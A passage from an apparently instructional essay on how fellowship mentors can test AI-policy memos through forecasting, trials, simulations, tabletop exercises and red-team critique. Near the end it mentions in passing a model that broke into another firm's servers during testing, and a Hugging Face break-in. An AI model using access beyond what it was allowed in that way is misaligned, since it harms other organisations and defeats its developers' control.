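The process group was more persuasive. Other forecasters changed their forecasts after reading 10.6% of its written reasons, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's. When readers changed their forecasts, their accuracy improved by about the same amount with either group's reasons. This is a warning for mentors, because a memo's readers also see only the reasons, and more persuasive reasons may not improve their judgment more.

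A better process score might have done better, and Chang and colleagues accept that they tried only one design. They also think their results apply best to moderately uncertain forecasts, with horizons of roughly 12 to 24 months. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that holding people accountable generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes worsened it. Forecasts about AI laws may be both highly random and politically charged. The hybrid seems the sensible choice for a fellowship, with weekly comments on the reasoning and scores for the forecasts that resolve.

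### Five questions from one memo

The incident-reporting memo needs some questions that do resolve. To find them, the mentee can write down what would have to be true for her recommendation to work. Lawyers must be able to tell which incidents count, legislators must want the law, companies must comply with it, and an agency must be able to run the scheme. The reports must also lead somebody to do something that makes a catastrophe less likely. For each claim, she asks what she would expect to see within a year if it were true.

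| Question | What the answer would tell her | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 August 2026, will two lawyers who each sort ten invented incidents using the memo's definition agree on at least eight? | Whether the definition is clear enough to apply | Whether it covers the incidents that matter |
| Will California's emergency agency deliver its first incident report by 1 January 2027? | Whether an agency can run such a scheme on time | Whether the report is any use, or her state's agency would manage as well |
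| Will that report count ten or more incidents? | Whether companies are reporting on the scale she assumed | Whether a low count means few incidents or poor compliance |
| Will a legislator in her state introduce a bill with a reporting duty by 31 March 2027? | Whether there is political demand, and how well she reads it | Whether the duty is a good idea, or her memo played any part |
| By 31 August 2027, will either house in California pass a bill to widen the definition of a reportable incident? | Whether lawmakers see a gap in the law she used as a model | Whether a wider definition would make anyone safer |

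Of the five questions, only the one about the lawyers resolves before she leaves London, and it may be the most useful. If the lawyers agree on only five incidents, she can rewrite the definition the next day.

California's report goes to legislators and the governor and may not be made public, so the mentee's question has to name in advance the source she will use to count the incidents, and say that she will cancel it if no reliable figure becomes public. She should also state her forecasts as numbers, because words can be misread. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had about a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that success was more likely than that.

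A question tests the memo best when people who disagree about the law would also disagree about the answer. Tetlock and colleagues argue that policy disputes usually hide conflicting predictions, and that vague wording keeps either side from being proved wrong. Suppose the mentee gives 80% to ten or more incidents, while a critic who expects companies to ignore the law gives 30%. If the report lists 14, she scores 0.04 and the critic 0.49. If it lists three, she scores 0.64 and the critic 0.09, and she would need to explain why her forecast was so far off. A question on which they both gave 90%, such as whether the report will arrive on time, would not help settle their argument.

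None of the five questions tests the last claim on her list, that the reports would make a catastrophe less likely. More questions of the same kind wouldn't test it either, and she shouldn't treat a good score on the five as a test of it.

### How many questions it takes

Even on questions that resolve, skill is hard to see. Suppose two mentees answer the same questions and one is truly better, by 0.02 in Brier score. That is about what an hour's training achieved in the tournament's first year. On any single question luck matters much more, so assume that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the better mentee's advantage at the 5% significance level, they would need

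*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 / 0.02)² = 28² = 784 questions.

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking luck for skill, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting real skill. Forecasters in the tournament's second year answered 65 questions on average. At that pace, answering 784 questions would take about twelve years.

The result depends heavily on the standard deviation, falling to 196 at 0.1 and rising to 1,764 at 0.3. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.2 for AI models' scores on individual questions, but the difference between two forecasters' scores could vary more or less than the scores themselves. The published test results from the accountability experiment imply a standard deviation of about 0.09 for the difference between the outcome and process groups, but those results average over hundreds of people,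 which removes much of the noise in one person's forecasts.

A very diligent mentee might answer 120 questions over twelve weeks, at ten a week, which would give her about a one in five chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02. With just the five questions from her memo, the better of two mentees would score higher only about 59% of the time, and less often if the answers are related, as they probably are when all five concern AI laws. A ranking of mentees based on such scores would mostly reflect luck.

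Larger differences take fewer questions to detect. In the middle two weeks of a question, superforecasters beat untrained people working alone by 0.10, a difference that about 32 questions are enough to detect. Gross overconfidence takes even fewer. If a mentee says 95% ten times and is wrong four times, her mentor can be fairly sure something is wrong, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in a thousand tries.

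A fellowship testing its own training would need about 45 to 200 people in each group to detect gains like those in the tournament, depending on which year's results it expects, and each person would have to answer dozens of questions. Even 45 per group would take about two GovAI cohorts.

A mentee can still learn from a single question if she uses the result to understand how the world works rather than to grade herself. If she gives a bill a 20% chance of reaching the floor and it gets there in a week, she can find out who pushed it through and check whether that person is involved next time. For more practice, she can use GJ Open, a public site that ranks forecasters by how much more accurate they are than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

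### Questions that resolve late or never

She needs another method for the claim about catastrophe. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking forecasters to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. In a simple version, two panels work separately on a question such as what share of serious AI incidents a reporting duty would prevent over ten years. The organisers score each member's estimate by its distance from the other panel's median, so they don't have to wait ten years for the outcome.

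Reciprocal scoring relies on what each forecaster expects of the others. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, they will naturally converge on the most accurate answer. In their first study, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and found that those using reciprocal scoring forecast as accurately as those scored on real outcomes, and that both groups were more accurate than a control group.

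The researchers could only test the method on questions with real outcomes, so its success on questions without them is an extrapolation. The method also can't catch an error that both panels share. If every skilled forecaster assumes that companies will report honestly, people will score better by assuming it too. And a mentee who has found something that everyone else missed will lose points for saying so, which is a drawback in a field that needs new ideas.

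It works better as a check on whether she understands the field. Her mentor could ask three experienced colleagues for their estimates and have her predict the median before she sees it. If she predicts 40% and the median is 15%, she has a specific disagreement to investigate, and one of the colleagues may know about a reporting scheme that failed. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests similar methods for research on catastrophes, including asking forecasters to predict how others will judge the impact of different ways to reduce risk.

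Another method is the conditional forecast. The mentee gives the probability of a serious incident if the legislature passes the law, and another probability if it doesn't. The difference between the two can be a badly wrong estimate of the law's effect, even when both forecasts are perfect.

Suppose next year is equally likely to be alarming or calm, depending on what AI systems do. Legislators act when they are worried, so the law has an 80% chance of passing in an alarming year and a 20% chance in a calm one. The chance of a serious incident in the year after that is:

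| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarming year | 40% | 30% |
| After a calm year | 10% | 5% |

The law reduces the risk in both alarming and calm years, by 7.5 percentage points on average. But if the law passes, there is an 80% chance that the year was alarming, so the right forecast is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If the law fails, the year was probably calm, and the right forecast is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Subtracting the second forecast from the first makes the law appear to add nine percentage points of risk.

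The law's effect is the difference between *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ in the same circumstances. Subtracting one forecast from the other instead compares *Y*₁ in circumstances where legislators pass the law with *Y*₀ in circumstances where they don't. The mentee could get the correct ten-point reduction by asking what happens if the law passes or fails in an alarming year. But she has to think of every such factor herself, and nobody will tell her if she has missed one.

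The scoring also has a gap, because if the legislature passes the law, only the 25% can be scored against the outcome. An advocate who privately believes 16% could announce 60% to frighten legislators into voting yes, and if it works, nobody will ever be able to score the exaggeration. Honest forecasters have a milder version of this problem, because they get no feedback on the half of the comparison they most need to learn about. Reciprocal scoring can score both halves, but only by measuring agreement with other forecasters.

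### From forecasting to recommending

The tournament researchers scored only forecasts, so their experiments don't show whether good forecasters also recommend good policies. There are reasons to expect some overlap. Superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics, which suggests that their skill didn't come only from knowing one subject. The habit of looking for comparison classes should also help someone judge a reporting duty, because she would then look at the reporting schemes in aviation and medicine.

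But the forecasters answered questions other people had written. A mentee has to work out which questions matter and think of policies nobody has proposed. She also needs to understand causes, whereas a forecaster can do very well with correlations. The perfect forecaster's estimates of 25% and 16% were both correct, but a legislator who relied on them would have voted against a law that reduced the risk.

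A mentor should therefore doubt a mentee's memo if she is repeatedly and badly wrong about what legislators and companies will do, because the memo depends on those predictions. If she is usually right about them, he can trust the memo's predictions more, but he still has to ask how she knows that the law would work.

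## Trials and simulations that show what would have happened otherwise

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets an intervention and who doesn't. The two groups are alike on average, so the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the intervention. Governments are unlikely to run such a trial on a frontier AI law, but a mentee can practise on trials of other interventions. She can also practise in simulated worlds, which a researcher can run once with a policy and once without.

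### How well people predict trials

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested how well academics could predict the effects of different incentives on a deliberately dull task. Participants had ten minutes to press "a" and "b" alternately and scored a point for each pair. The incentive varied between conditions, which included paying for points, delaying the payment and telling people how others had done. 208 academic experts saw the results of three conditions and then predicted the average score in the other 15.

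The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the real results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose two fellows predict that an intervention will raise compliance by 2 and 10 percentage points, and it raises it by 5. Their squared errors are 9 and 25, or 17 on average. Their average forecast is 6, which has a squared error of only 1. The other 16 is the variance of their forecasts, and the same sum holds for a group of any size:

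average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts

A mentee who does worse than the average of her cohort has no reason to worry, since most of the cohort will also do worse than it.

Expertise gave forecasters only a limited advantage. DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects better than the non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness. That should worry anyone who gives policy advice, because to recommend a policy is mainly to claim that it will work better than the alternatives. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or experience of similar settings were no more accurate than other experts. DellaVigna and Pope could also use signs such as effort and performance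 on other forecasts to identify a group of non-experts who did better than the experts.

Experts can also be compared with a simple rule that predicts every intervention will have no effect. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) applied this rule to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. Across several sets of experiments, rules about this simple did at least as well as the professionals, who tended to overestimate the interventions' effects.

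Forecasters had similar trouble predicting the results of a megastudy, a single large trial that compares many interventions on the same population and outcome. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman et al., 2021) tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise among about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Outside judges, including public health professors and behavioural science practitioners, failed to predict which programmes would work best.

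Results from one task and one gym chain could be unusual. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) piloted a way to collect forecasts for many studies, and the Social Science Prediction Platform opened the same year. Researchers post a study's design there and gather predictions before anyone has seen the results. DellaVigna and Vivalt later analysed the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was quite informative. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists in a study's field were no more accurate than other academics. More confident forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

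### Finished trials as exercises

A mentor can turn a finished trial into an exercise of about 15 minutes. He tells the mentee who took part, what each group received, how the researchers measured the outcome and how the control group did. She writes down the effect she expects, a range she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the actual effect, and her main reason. Then she reads the results section.

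She should also record how the rule of predicting no effect would have done. Suppose she tries four invented trials of ways to get companies to file a safety form on time, with effects in percentage points:

| Intervention | Her prediction | Result | Her squared error | Squared error of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter appealing to public duty | +12 | +3 | 81 | 9 |
| A form half as long | +5 | +6 | 1 | 36 |
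| A public list of late filers | +10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A phone call two days before the deadline | +8 | +9 | 1 | 81 |

She was nearly right twice, but her average error is 46 and the rule's is 32. She can learn more from the pattern of her errors than from their average. She predicted well when the intervention made filing simpler or harder to forget, and badly when it relied on conscience or embarrassment. Four trials are too few to establish this, but she can look for the pattern in the next ten, and she has a reason to reread the paragraph of her memo where she expects companies to report for the sake of their reputation.

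At four trials a week, she would finish 48 in a twelve-week fellowship. If her 80% ranges are well calibrated, about 38 of them should contain the result. If only 30 do, that is about three standard deviations below the expected number, and she is almost certainly overconfident.

Journals prefer striking results, so a mentee who practises on published successes will learn to expect large effects. Megastudies are better material because they also report the failures. The mentor should allow for the trial's margin of error, since a prediction of +5 isn't wrong if the researchers found +3, give or take 4. The mentee also must not know the result beforehand. Developers of AI forecasters have the same problem. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a test in which AI agents answer 1,907 questions that have already resolved, searching a frozen copy of the internet so that they can't look up the answers.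 The mentor has to pick trials that the mentee hasn't heard of, and she should make her predictions without her AI assistant, because its training data may include the paper.

The exercise gives her practice at estimating the size of an effect from a description of the intervention and the people who receive it, which forecasting whether a bill will pass does not. It is unproven that 48 trials would make her better at this. On the prediction platform, a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other people, but repeat forecasters in general were not, and the motivated ones may have been better from the start.

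A mentee could practise on historical records as well as trials. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which historians predict the contents of documents that the organisers have already read, such as newly released government files, and record their reasons and confidence. The proposal has no results yet. A mentor could adapt it by giving the mentee the founding documents of an old reporting scheme for aviation or medical devices and asking her to predict how many reports arrived in its third year. She would learn how reporting schemes develop, which is closer to her subject than key-pressing. But she would see only what happened with the scheme in place, so the exercise couldn't teach her what the scheme achieved.

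### Worlds that can be run twice

People draw lessons from history by imagining what would have happened otherwise. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conversation with Nathan Labenz, Tetlock gives the end of the Soviet Union as an example. Conservatives concluded that Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals concluded that the Soviet economy would have failed anyway. Both conclusions depended on what would have happened if Carter had won the 1980 election, which neither side could check. Tetlock calls these imagined alternatives "imaginary control groups".

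The US intelligence community has a practical interest in claims about what would have happened otherwise, because its post-mortems depend on them. A review might conclude that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. IARPA sought teams for a programme on such claims in its *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017). On the programme's page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, it conceded there was little evidence that the lessons organisations draw are usually right. Mentors draw such lessons too, when they tell a mentee that her memo would have been well received if she had talked to the agency first.

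FOCUS tested people on simulations because researchers can't rerun real history. According to Tetlock, IARPA chose the computer game *Civilization 5*, in which rival societies build cities, trade and fight. Like real politics, the game is complicated, depends heavily on early events and involves chance, but researchers can go back, change one decision and see what follows. Tetlock, Mellers and some of their superforecasters entered a team, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

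Little is public about what FOCUS found. IARPA claims that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past and that hundreds of people made predictions in it, but its summary gives no accuracy figures and doesn't identify a method that worked. A mentor can therefore borrow the idea of the exercise from FOCUS, but not a technique with known results. Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" that people who reason well about a simulated world will do better in the real one. He said the ultimate validation would be for participants to reason better when they returned to the real world, but IARPA's summary mentions no such test.

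A newer project, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), has published more detail. It uses Freeciv, a free game of the same type, mainly to test AI models. A forecaster reads a report on the game world at turn 60, with about 300 lines of figures and some maps, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270. To test a policy, the researchers copy the saved game, make one change (such as turning a country into a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury) and play on. Both copies have the same past, so this avoids the problem in conditional forecasts where a law can look harmful because legislators pass it in alarming years.

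Reruns can also remove most of the luck from a score. Lee and colleagues suggest playing the same starting position many times with different random events and comparing the forecast with how often the event occurs. If the event's true chance is *p*, luck's share of the expected Brier score falls from *p*(1 − *p*) for a single run to *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* for *N* runs. When the true chance is 70%, luck contributes 0.21 in a single run, far more than the 0.01 penalty for forecasting 60%. With 100 runs, luck contributes only 0.0021, so the mistake is easy to detect. A mentee could then learn more from one question than from dozens of real-world questions.

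The results so far should lower expectations. In a pilot, ten people from the general population each answered 24 questions about cities, technologies and treasuries. Their combined forecasts had an average error of 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly over all the answers would have given 0.152, so they did no better than someone who hadn't read the report. The researchers attribute this partly to a small sample and a demanding task. Nobody in the pilot answered questions about interventions or practised long enough to show whether people improve.

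All nine AI models that the researchers examined forecast the altered worlds better when they knew about the intervention. But in one check Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.36 on the republic questions, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time (lower is better). Without any intervention, the nine models' average score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. If forecasts fail at long range even in a game with fixed rules, a mentee should be modest in her claims about what her law will do in 2040.

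### Role-play and tabletop exercises

Computer games imitate lawyers, lobbyists and officials poorly, so some researchers have people play these roles. Kesten Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) tested whether role-play can predict what the parties to a real dispute will do. Green wrote disguised descriptions of six past conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, and listed several possible decisions for each. Some participants read the descriptions and picked the most likely decision, and game theorists did the same using game theory. Others played the parties and negotiated until they reached a decision.

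The people using unaided judgment were right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%. Most of the role-players were students, so they weren't drawing on long experience of such disputes. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) then tried the easier method of asking people to imagine themselves in each party's position. Over nine conflicts, these people were right 31% to 33% of the time, little better than chance (28%), while groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The interaction seems to matter, because one person can imagine what the company wants but has trouble imagining what it will do after the agency's third reply.

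These differences are impressive, but Green's 158 role-play forecasts covered only six conflicts, and another six might have shown a different gap. Whoever wrote the role descriptions could also have known the outcome and accidentally biased them towards it. The conflicts also suited the method, because each had a few parties and an imminent decision. Role-play may help predict whether a company will fight a reporting bill, but Green's results give no reason to think it can predict whether the law will prevent a catastrophe.

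In tabletop exercises, people role-play possible futures. Players act as governments, companies or other actors and announce their moves, and a facilitator decides what follows. The best-known exercise on AI is *Intelligence Rising*. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described an early version that they had tried at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 players. They wanted to train people who work on AI and to explore possible futures, and they called their findings preliminary.

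Four years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Races between players tended to make the game world unstable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to keep them intact. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and sudden crises upset everyone's plans. The facilitators, who have watched more of these games than almost anyone, believe that the game shows players how complicated AI governance is. But they run the game themselves, and they didn't compare players with similar people who hadn't played or test whether anyone's later work improved.

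The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote *AI 2027*, runs exercises in which players take roles such as the US president, the head of an AI company and the AI systems themselves. It held about 25 while preparing the scenario, so the writers and players learned from each other. The games are therefore useful for finding plot turns the writers had missed. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of what the players learned.

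A fellowship could measure fairly cheaply how playing an exercise affects its fellows' memos. It would randomly pick half its fellows to play before revising their memos, and let the other half play afterwards so that nobody misses out. Readers who don't know which half each fellow was in would then count the reactions by companies, courts and rival governments that each memo addresses. The fellowship would need about 25 fellows in each half, or roughly one of GovAI's London cohorts, for an 80% chance of detecting a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations. It would need about 63 in each half for the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

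### What the designer put in

The main objection to all simulations is that players get feedback on the designer's model of the world, whether or not it is right. In Freeciv, the game's code determines what effect 500 extra gold has. In a tabletop exercise, a company that hides an incident gets caught if the facilitator thinks such companies get caught. A mentee who plays five times with the same facilitator may learn mostly the facilitator's opinions, and feel confident in them from having seen them play out in the game. In Hogarth's terms, the game is then a wicked environment.

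Lee and colleagues accept a version of this, warning that their rules are fixed and their computer opponents follow scripts, so skill at the game may not carry over to opponents who adapt. Military historians are slightly better placed. Barnett, Citino and colleagues (2026) describe wargames at the RAND Corporation in which players refight the Battle of Gettysburg with technology that armies could realistically have used in 1863. The designers can at least check that their game, played with the original weapons, produces something like the original battle. Designers of AI exercises have no comparable event to check against. If a game from the AI Futures Project ends much like *AI 2027*, that doesn't count as confirmation, because the same people's assumptions went into both.

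Trials avoid this problem because their results come from the real world, but researchers randomise things they can give to hundreds or thousands of separate people, with an outcome they can measure soon. An AI law applies to a few companies that watch each other, hire lawyers and lobby for amendments. A researcher who learns from a trial that reminder letters raise compliance by three points therefore still knows little about how a company with billions at stake will interpret the word "incident" in an AI law.

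Some parts of her proposal resemble the interventions tested in trials, though. A state agency could give a random half of a group of safety engineers a one-page reporting form and the other half a six-page one, then compare how accurately they classify invented incidents. Practice on finished trials should help her predict the result, which could be available before the legislature votes.

An exercise can be useful even if it isn't very realistic, because the mentee can check any loophole a player finds against the text of her bill. Suppose a colleague playing a company's lawyer says that his client's model broke into another firm's servers during testing, and that he won't report it because the duty covers only released models. He may be a bad guide to how often companies would do this, but the mentee can check in five minutes whether her draft covers models in testing. If someone had played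 that lawyer for California's legislators in 2025, they might have noticed the same gap in SB 53 a year before the break-in at Hugging Face exposed it.

A loophole that a player finds in a simulation is real if the text allows it, but a plan that survives may have done so because the players were tired, polite or unfamiliar with company law. The mentor should therefore recruit players who know the roles, such as a former company lawyer or an agency official, and ask them to try to defeat the plan. Afterwards, the mentee can ignore who won, but she should write down each move that hurt the plan and find out whether the real actor could make it.

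## Experiments on red-team review, critique and debriefing

In a red-team review, the mentor asks people to look for ways to defeat the plan in the mentee's draft memo, as a colleague playing a company's lawyer does in a tabletop exercise, but without the game. (AI companies also use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave, which is a different activity.) The mentee gets the results within a week, years before the law she proposes could have any effect. Whether she can conclude from them that the memo is sound depends on which flaws critics can find.

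### Reviewing one draft

Suppose she finishes a draft in week eight. Her mentor first identifies the claims that matter most by asking whether the recommendation would still hold if each one were false. She writes in the memo that California passed its law in 38 weeks. If the true figure were 50, nothing much would change. She also writes that companies will report honestly, that the agency will understand the reports and that somebody will act on them. If any of these is false, the law will do very little. Critics who don't know which claims matter tend to list typos and quibbles, because those are easiest to find.

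He then gives each claim to one or two critics, such as a former agency official for the claim about the agency and a lawyer for the definition of "incident". Critics who share a claim should write their comments before they talk to each other. The mentee shouldn't choose the critics, since she will probably choose people who like her proposal.

The critics read the sources behind each claim and trace it back to the original measurement. Claims often change as they are repeated. For example, one author may offer a figure as a rough example, and later authors may cite it as fact. If the memo says that incident reporting made flying safer, the critic should find out who counted the accidents and what they compared them with.

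One critic also writes the strongest case against the recommendation, in about a page. A weak case can do harm, because the mentee will refute it easily and think her memo is sound. The best check is to show the page to somebody who opposes such laws and ask whether he would have argued the same.

The mentee answers every objection in writing. She can accept it, reject it and give her reason, or say what evidence would settle it. The mentor keeps a record of what changed:

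| Objection | Her answer | Change to the memo |
|---|---|---|
| The definition leaves out models still in testing | Correct | New wording covers testing and internal use |
| The source for the aviation claim counts reports, not accidents | Correct | She deletes the claim |
| A state law would drive developers away | Wrong, because the duty applies wherever a developer is based | One sentence explains this |
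| Companies will report only what journalists would have found anyway | She doesn't know | She adds a forecast and states her doubt |

The last row may be the most valuable, because anyone who reads it in 2029 can see that she knew about the problem and how seriously she took it.

### Criticism as training

Finding the weak step in someone else's argument takes much the same skill as avoiding one in your own, so several people have proposed red-team review as training for new researchers. The proposals came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and careful reasoning. In *Red teaming papers as an EA training exercise?*, Zhang (2021) suggested checking the movement's own research for inaccuracies and half-truths, which would also give people more reason to trust the work that survived. Zhang's suggested targets included AI safety papers,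 assessments of the movement's main organisations and Tetlock's research on forecasting. In February 2022, Max Räuker and colleagues proposed entire fellowships of this kind in *Idea: Red-teaming fellowships* (listed as further reading in EA Forum's *Red teaming*).

Zhang compared the idea to Jepsen, a project that rigorously tests database systems. The comparison makes policy review sound easier than it is, because two good critics can disagree about whether an argument has failed, whereas a database either loses data during a test or keeps it.

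The organisation Training for Good turned the idea into a programme called the Red Team Challenge, scheduled for 7 May to 4 June 2022. Participants began with a workshop of two to three hours. Over the next four weeks, teams of two to four people criticised one claim, spending about 16 hours each. The organisers encouraged them to publish their critiques, and experienced researchers gave them feedback and chose a winner. Sixteen hours is about 3% of a twelve-week fellowship, so a mentor could easily copy the format.

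The Challenge wasn't designed to measure whether anyone became a better researcher. Each team wrote one critique, there was no comparison group, and the only score was the judges' opinion, though experienced readers often disagree about quality. A mentor can get a firmer measure by planting errors in a sound memo. For example, he might change four figures, add three citations that don't support their sentences and remove three steps from the argument. The mentee looks for the flaws, and he tells her that afternoon which ones she missed. If she finds all the wrong figures but none of the missing steps, she knows to practise spotting gaps in arguments. However, the exercise only covers flaws the mentor could think of.

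### Assigned critics and real opponents

A mentor who can't find an opponent of the law may ask a supporter to play one. Psychologists have studied this role, the devil's advocate, for decades. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than others. Valacich and Schwenk, in a paper on groups that make decisions in person or by computer, similarly concluded that in past research, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both worked better than relying on unchallenged expert advice. In dialectical inquiry, one side argues for a plan and the other for a rival plan built on opposite assumptions.

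*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two methods in an experiment with 25 groups. The groups worked on a complicated planning task with no obvious solution, which is closer to writing a memo than most laboratory tasks are. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. The mentee needs better assumptions most, since her argument depends on what companies and agencies will do. But the researchers rated the assumptions without being able to see whether plans based on them would have worked.

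Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, asked whether it matters if critics believe what they argue. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which people discussed how much compensation someone should receive. Each participant learned that two others agreed with her on a low sum. In some groups, the remaining person argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted all the arguments and used the same ones in both cases. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

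The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, whereas a sincere dissenter got them to think in new directions. In a follow-up, Nemeth's team also counted and rated the solutions people came up with. Sincere dissent again did better, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate believed what he was arguing. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a real dissenter stimulates other people's thinking, and that it is hard to argue with someone who is only pretending. She adds that a challenge to a unanimous majority frees people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong.

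These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared devil's advocates with no criticism, while Nemeth compared them with sincere critics. Applying either result to policy work requires some guesswork. The question of how much compensation to award had no correct answer, so Nemeth could show that people thought more widely but not that they made better decisions. However, De Dreu and Weingart cite experiments by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion.

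However, De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis of team studies found that teams with more conflict about their work generally performed worse. This may be partly because struggling teams argue more, but quarrels also use up time and goodwill. A mentor can get most of the benefit of disagreement with little lost time or goodwill by sending the draft to one person who really opposes the law and asking for a page of objections. If he has to assign the opponent's role to a supporter, the mentee should watch for the reaction Nemeth found by checking whether the discussion improved her memo or only gave her more reasons for the old one.

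### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A mentee can also try to criticise her own reasoning using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method intelligence agencies teach that is meant to stop analysts from clinging to the first explanation they think of. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. She rates how well each piece fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation whose total is closest to zero. If California's first report lists three incidents, the mentee might compare three explanations: there were few incidents, companies hid them, or the law defined them too narrowly.

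*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out an obvious weakness in the scoring, which counts only negative ratings. Suppose one explanation gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins by −1 to −2, although almost nothing supports it. Agencies adopted the method despite this weakness. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons, a 2004 law required American analysts to use structured techniques of this kind. The US government's handbook calls this method highly effective but cites no evidence.

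*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised test on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. The analysts averaged 14 months' experience, so they were close to mentees in that respect. Half of them had half a day's training in the method and then used it, while the others worked as they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him.

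Because the researchers had set all the probabilities, they could calculate the right answer. The most likely tribe made up 30% of the population and the runner-up 45%. The 12 facts favoured the smaller tribe by about 2.2 to 1, and Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

(30 / 45) × 2.2 ≈ 1.5

The smaller tribe was therefore about one and a half times as likely as the larger one (46% against 31%).

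Nine of the 25 analysts who used the method chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 others whose answers the researchers could judge. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group. The trained analysts were more thorough in some ways, with 20 considering which facts best distinguished the tribes, compared with 8 of the untrained. But only 3 of the trained analysts took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the untrained, and 9 of the trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own analysis.

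The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With 25 people in each group, it could reliably detect a benefit only if the method raised the success rate from a third to about 70%. But when Mandel and colleagues compared the probabilities the same analysts gave for each tribe, the untrained group was slightly more accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), a later experiment, also found no evidence that the method improves such judgments. Accuracy did improve when Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities afterwards to obey the rules of probability (the four tribes must add up to 100%, for example) and then averaged them across people, which cut the average error by 61%.

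Beginners may still benefit from the method. Lehner and colleagues tested it on 24 people in 2008 and found that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation in people without analytic experience, but not in analysts. The mentee can draw the table to make sure she has considered several explanations. She should then keep the evidence in favour as well as the evidence against, and start from how common each explanation is. If most new reporting schemes get few reports in their first year, a low count in California is weak evidence of whether companies are hiding anything.

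### The premortem and its 30%

Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, popularised another exercise, the premortem, in Harvard Business Review (2007). The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until none are left, and the leader revises the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent until then said the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

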